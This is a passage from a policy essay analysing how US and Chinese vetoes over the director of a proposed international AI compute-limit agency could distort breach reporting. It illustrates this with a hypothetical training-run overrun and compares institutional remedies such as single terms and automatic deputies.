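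Scher and colleagues write that their proposed Council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, which oversees nuclear inspections. The Board is a weak precedent for the two vetoes, because none of its members can block a decision alone. The Council could admit more members, but each would bring another veto. If the other three permanent members of the Security Council joined, a director who took one controversial decision would face five possible vetoes instead of two. In the earlier illustration, that increase more than doubled the director's risk of losing the job.

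### Three routes to a veto

The MIRI draft would put the veto in the founding treaty. This is the most transparent route, because everyone can read the rule before joining, but it is also the hardest to reverse. Amending the UN Charter, for example, requires the consent of the same five states that benefit from the veto.

A veto could also affect the choice of director indirectly, through the Secretary-General. If the agency belonged to the UN, its founders might let the Secretary-General appoint the director or propose a name to the General Assembly. No government would then have a formal veto over the director, but the Secretary-General would owe his or her own job to the five permanent members. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, for example, helped an American become head of UNICEF although a Finn had more support on its board.

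The scientific panel already depends on the Secretary-General in this way for its list of members and its staff support. António Guterres drew up the first list despite Washington's objection, in his second term, when he no longer needed an American vote. The members' terms end in February 2029. If the Assembly keeps the panel, the next list will probably come from a Secretary-General who could still seek another term.

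This influence is weaker than a veto written into the treaty, since a Secretary-General can resist it and the Assembly can reject a list. But it would expose the agency to deadlocks over choosing a Secretary-General. If nobody succeeds Guterres on 1 January 2027, a UN agency that needs a new director that month might have to wait.

The remaining route is informal pressure, which needs no rule at all. The MIRI draft would leave the agency open to it in several ways:

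- **Money.** The members of the Executive Council would pay the whole regular budget. If the United States and China shared it equally, each would pay half, about twice the American share of the IAEA's budget in 2005.
- **Data.** The technical body would rely mainly on governments' own intelligence to find secret projects, and a government displeased with the director could pass on less of it.
- **Withdrawal.** Scher and colleagues think no agreement is viable unless both countries belong to it. A threat by either one to leave would therefore threaten the whole arrangement.

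The campaign against Bustani suggests that a large contributor can remove an agency's head without a veto. The formal rule still matters, because the informal methods also hurt the government that uses them. If Washington stopped paying or left, it would lose the inspections of Chinese laboratories that were its main reason for joining. A government loses much less by refusing to reappoint a director, and it can do so without giving a reason.

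### A suspected breach at an American laboratory

Suppose an agency like the one in the MIRI draft exists, and the United States and China can each veto its director's appointment and reappointment. Suppose also that the director decides whether the agency formally reports a suspected breach.

China could block a candidate who used to be an engineer at a leading American AI company, and the United States could block one who had advised a Chinese company. This would be a common problem, because few people outside the two countries have worked on the most advanced systems. To estimate how many researchers an agency would have to watch, Scher and colleagues added up the contributors credited on six leading models and got 2,708. All six models came from American or Chinese companies.

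China's position on Taiwan would narrow the field further. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so the director would have to arrange inspections there, and China would study each candidate's past statements about the island. In 1996 China was ready to block a Senegalese candidate for Secretary-General because his government had recognised Taiwan.

Both governments finally accept a telecommunications regulator from a small neutral country. She is competent and has never criticised either government, but she depends on her staff for technical judgments.

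Three years later, a year before her term ends, her staff bring her a puzzle about an American laboratory. The draft prohibits any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. The laboratory declared a 20-day run on 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do up to 989 trillion calculations a second. At half that speed, the run would use about 8.5 × 10²³ calculations, which is legal.

The meters show the chips were busy for 26 days. The laboratory broke the limit if they were training at the same speed throughout, which would make the total 1.1 × 10²⁴, but not if they averaged only 40 per cent of their top speed, which would make it 8.9 × 10²³. The company says the chips spent the last six days running finished models for customers, but part of its log for those days is missing.

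The director cannot hide the discrepancy from Beijing, because the draft requires the technical body to give both governments all its information, unfiltered. She can decide only how the agency describes it. If she reports a suspected breach, Washington may veto her second term. If she accepts the company's explanation, Beijing may conclude that she is protecting an American company and veto a second term itself.

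Her safest course is to do neither, and instead ask for more records, describe the matter as under review and let the year pass. The evidence might justify waiting, since an innocent explanation is quite possible. But nobody outside her office could tell whether she was waiting for better data or for her reappointment. Mohamed ElBaradei had similar discretion over whether to call Iran's breaches noncompliance.

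A false report could also do more harm here than in most inspection work. The draft allows governments to act against a project if they have credible evidence that it aims at superintelligence, and it presumes that any unauthorised training above the limit has that aim. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb computers. A careful director would hesitate even if she weren't seeking a second term. The veto adds a bad reason to delay, her wish to be reappointed, and makes it harder to tell whether she is delaying for good reasons.

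If the laboratory were Chinese, the director would face the same choice with the roles of Washington and Beijing reversed, but the evidence might be harder to use. The agency would rely heavily on intelligence from governments, so the most damaging material about a Chinese laboratory might come from the United States. Beijing could then dismiss her report as American propaganda, and she might be unable to answer without revealing how Washington had obtained the material.

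Both governments might also want the director to stay silent, for example if each had a laboratory that had gone slightly over the limit. She could then lose both votes by reporting either laboratory. The other member states might want to know, but they could not help her because they would have no vote, even if the Council invited them to its discussions.

### From the report to a vacancy

Suppose the director reports the American laboratory anyway. China asks for an inspection, and the United States blocks it, as the consensus rule allows. The United States can also prevent the Council from declaring a violation. The director's report therefore has no official consequence for the laboratory, but it embarrasses the American government, which refuses to reappoint her a year later.

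China does not want to reward this, so it rejects every successor the United States suggests. The director's term ends with no replacement. Much of the agency's work continues, because the limits remain in force and both governments run their own verification. But nobody can make emergency changes to the limits, and the technical body cannot propose permanent ones without a director.

A fixed limit on computation allows more capable systems as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit after a six-month vacancy would produce a system that would have needed about 1.7 times as much computation when the vacancy began. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, so the increase in capability should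 be smaller if those restrictions worked.

The government whose laboratory is under suspicion might gain from the delay, since pressing the case would require a new director. But the other government could retaliate. Under the draft, inspectors from both countries must approve in writing any training run above 10²² calculations, a hundredth of the legal maximum. China could refuse to approve American runs until Washington agreed on a director. Washington could do the same to Chinese runs, and then either the two governments would strike a bargain or the agreement would collapse.

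### What each remedy would change

Six changes to the rules could help at different points in this story.

| Remedy | Choosing the director | Reporting the breach | Vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single term | Each veto matters more | No second term to lose | Still possible |
| A veto on first appointment only | Each veto matters more | Neither government can end her tenure alone | Less likely after a first term |
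| A shortlist from an expert panel | Better-qualified candidates | Little change | Avoidable if vetoes are limited |
| A deadline with a fallback vote | A veto only causes delay | Depends on who votes | Ends by a known date |
| An automatic deputy | A second post to fight over | Less to gain by removing her | Work continues |
| Findings issued by inspectors | Less at stake | She cannot delay the finding | Findings continue |

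A single term would remove the threat that Washington used in the hypothetical case. The founders could replace two four-year terms with one of eight years, which would require no more new directors than if everyone served both terms. But a director might prove incompetent or favour one side. The Council could recall her only by consensus, so the government she favoured could keep her in office for all eight years. A five-year term would limit the damage, but over a forty-year halt the Council would have to agree on eight directors instead of five.

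If the veto applied only to the first appointment, reappointment would need a different rule. One possibility is to renew the director's term unless both governments object. She would no longer have to please both to keep her job, but she might favor one in return for its protection. A vote by all the member states would avoid this but give her a reason to court whichever group had the most votes, whereas limiting her to a single term would avoid both problems.

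Guterres said he chose the UN panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by two UN agencies and the UN's office for digital technology, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. So experts can narrow down a large international field. But Washington complained that the process was not transparent, and Ukraine abstained partly because the member nominated by Russia was reportedly close to a Russian state-owned bank. Governments would argue just as much about who sat on a panel that drew up a shortlist for director.

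A shortlist would be more effective if it also limited the number of vetoes. If the experts propose three people and each of the two governments may strike out one, at least one name always remains. If both governments strike out the same person, two remain, and the experts can choose between them. With five veto holders, the list would need six names. India's 1950 plan did not limit how many names each permanent member could strike out.

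This method would guarantee a director, but not one whom both governments accept. A government that disliked all three candidates could remove only one, and might then refuse to work with the winner, as the Soviet Union did with Trygve Lie. The experts could also decide the result by proposing three very similar people. The method would be reasonable only if both governments trusted the experts enough to accept these risks in order to avoid a vacancy.

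A deadline could instead let all the member states vote if the two governments had not agreed by, for example, two months before the end of a term. The veto would then only delay a candidate, and a government that expected to win the vote would have little reason to compromise beforehand. Washington would probably not expect to win, since it lost the vote on the scientific panel by 117 to 2 and many of its allies publicly welcomed the result. Drawing lots between each government's preferred candidate would treat the two equally, but the winner would take office as one side's choice.

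The simplest protection against the succession gap that the UN faces in 2026 is a deputy who automatically takes over with full powers. Washington could not then stall an investigation by leaving the director's post empty. But a government that preferred the deputy could veto every other candidate, and the deputy might stay in charge for years. The founders could reduce this risk by barring the deputy from becoming director and limiting how long he or she could serve as acting director. They would also have to avoid giving each government its own deputy with a say over decisions, which would recreate much of Khrushchev's proposed troika.

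The last remedy would take the decision away from the director. Inspectors would send their findings to member states on a fixed date, and the director would run the agency and handle diplomacy. In the American case, the inspectors could report that the run used between 8.5 × 10²³ and 1.1 × 10²⁴ calculations, and that they could not narrow the range because a log was missing. This would be more honest than accusing the company or clearing it.

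But inspectors can come under pressure too. Under the MIRI draft, the inspected government and the one requesting an inspection must both approve the team, so an inspector who offended either might not work again. Long contracts would help, as the UN's planners recognised in 1945, and so would rules agreed in advance. Britain's delegate asked the scientific panel to decide how it would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedure.

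Automatic findings would also produce false alarms. If the agency monitored 500 sites and each had a 1 per cent annual chance of an innocent discrepancy, inspectors would issue about five misleading findings a year. A director with good judgment could clear up some of these privately before they caused a crisis. Sending findings to every member state would also expose more commercial and military secrets than sending them only to Washington and Beijing.

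For the hypothetical case, a single term and a deputy who takes over automatically when the post is empty seem the best combination. Neither government could threaten to block the director's reappointment, and they would gain little by leaving the post empty. Both would keep their say over who gets the job. Inspectors' findings would add protection, but only if the inspectors were themselves secure.

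### Would Washington and Beijing join without a veto?

Both governments might refuse to join an agency whose director they could not veto. Without them, the agency could not inspect most of the laboratories that matter, so a badly designed agency with both countries might be better than a well-designed one without them. Scher and colleagues similarly argue for giving the two countries so much control because these countries lead the world in AI and would have an outsized say in any agreement.

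American policy makes this reply somewhat more convincing. An American official said of the scientific panel that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Inquirer. The panel can only write reports, so an agency with access to American laboratories would presumably meet much stronger resistance.

The United States joined the IAEA and the OPCW without a veto over the choice of their directors-general. But in the IAEA's early years it could usually count on a majority, as it did when it helped elect Sigvard Eklund in 1961. The vote on the scientific panel suggests that it could not count on a majority on AI, which gives it more reason to want a veto now.

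Still, the United States and China could each have a veto over the director's first appointment but not over reappointment. The MIRI draft would also let each of them block inspections, findings of violation and permanent changes to the limits, so neither would need a veto over reappointment to protect itself from being outvoted.

A second veto, over reappointment, would mainly give each government influence over what the director says in public, because its other powers could not prevent an embarrassing report. The United States or China might want that influence, or might fear being stuck with a director who had turned against it. A shorter single term would address that fear. If either government still insisted on the second veto, the other founders would have to decide whether having that government as a member was worth giving the director a reason to keep quiet.
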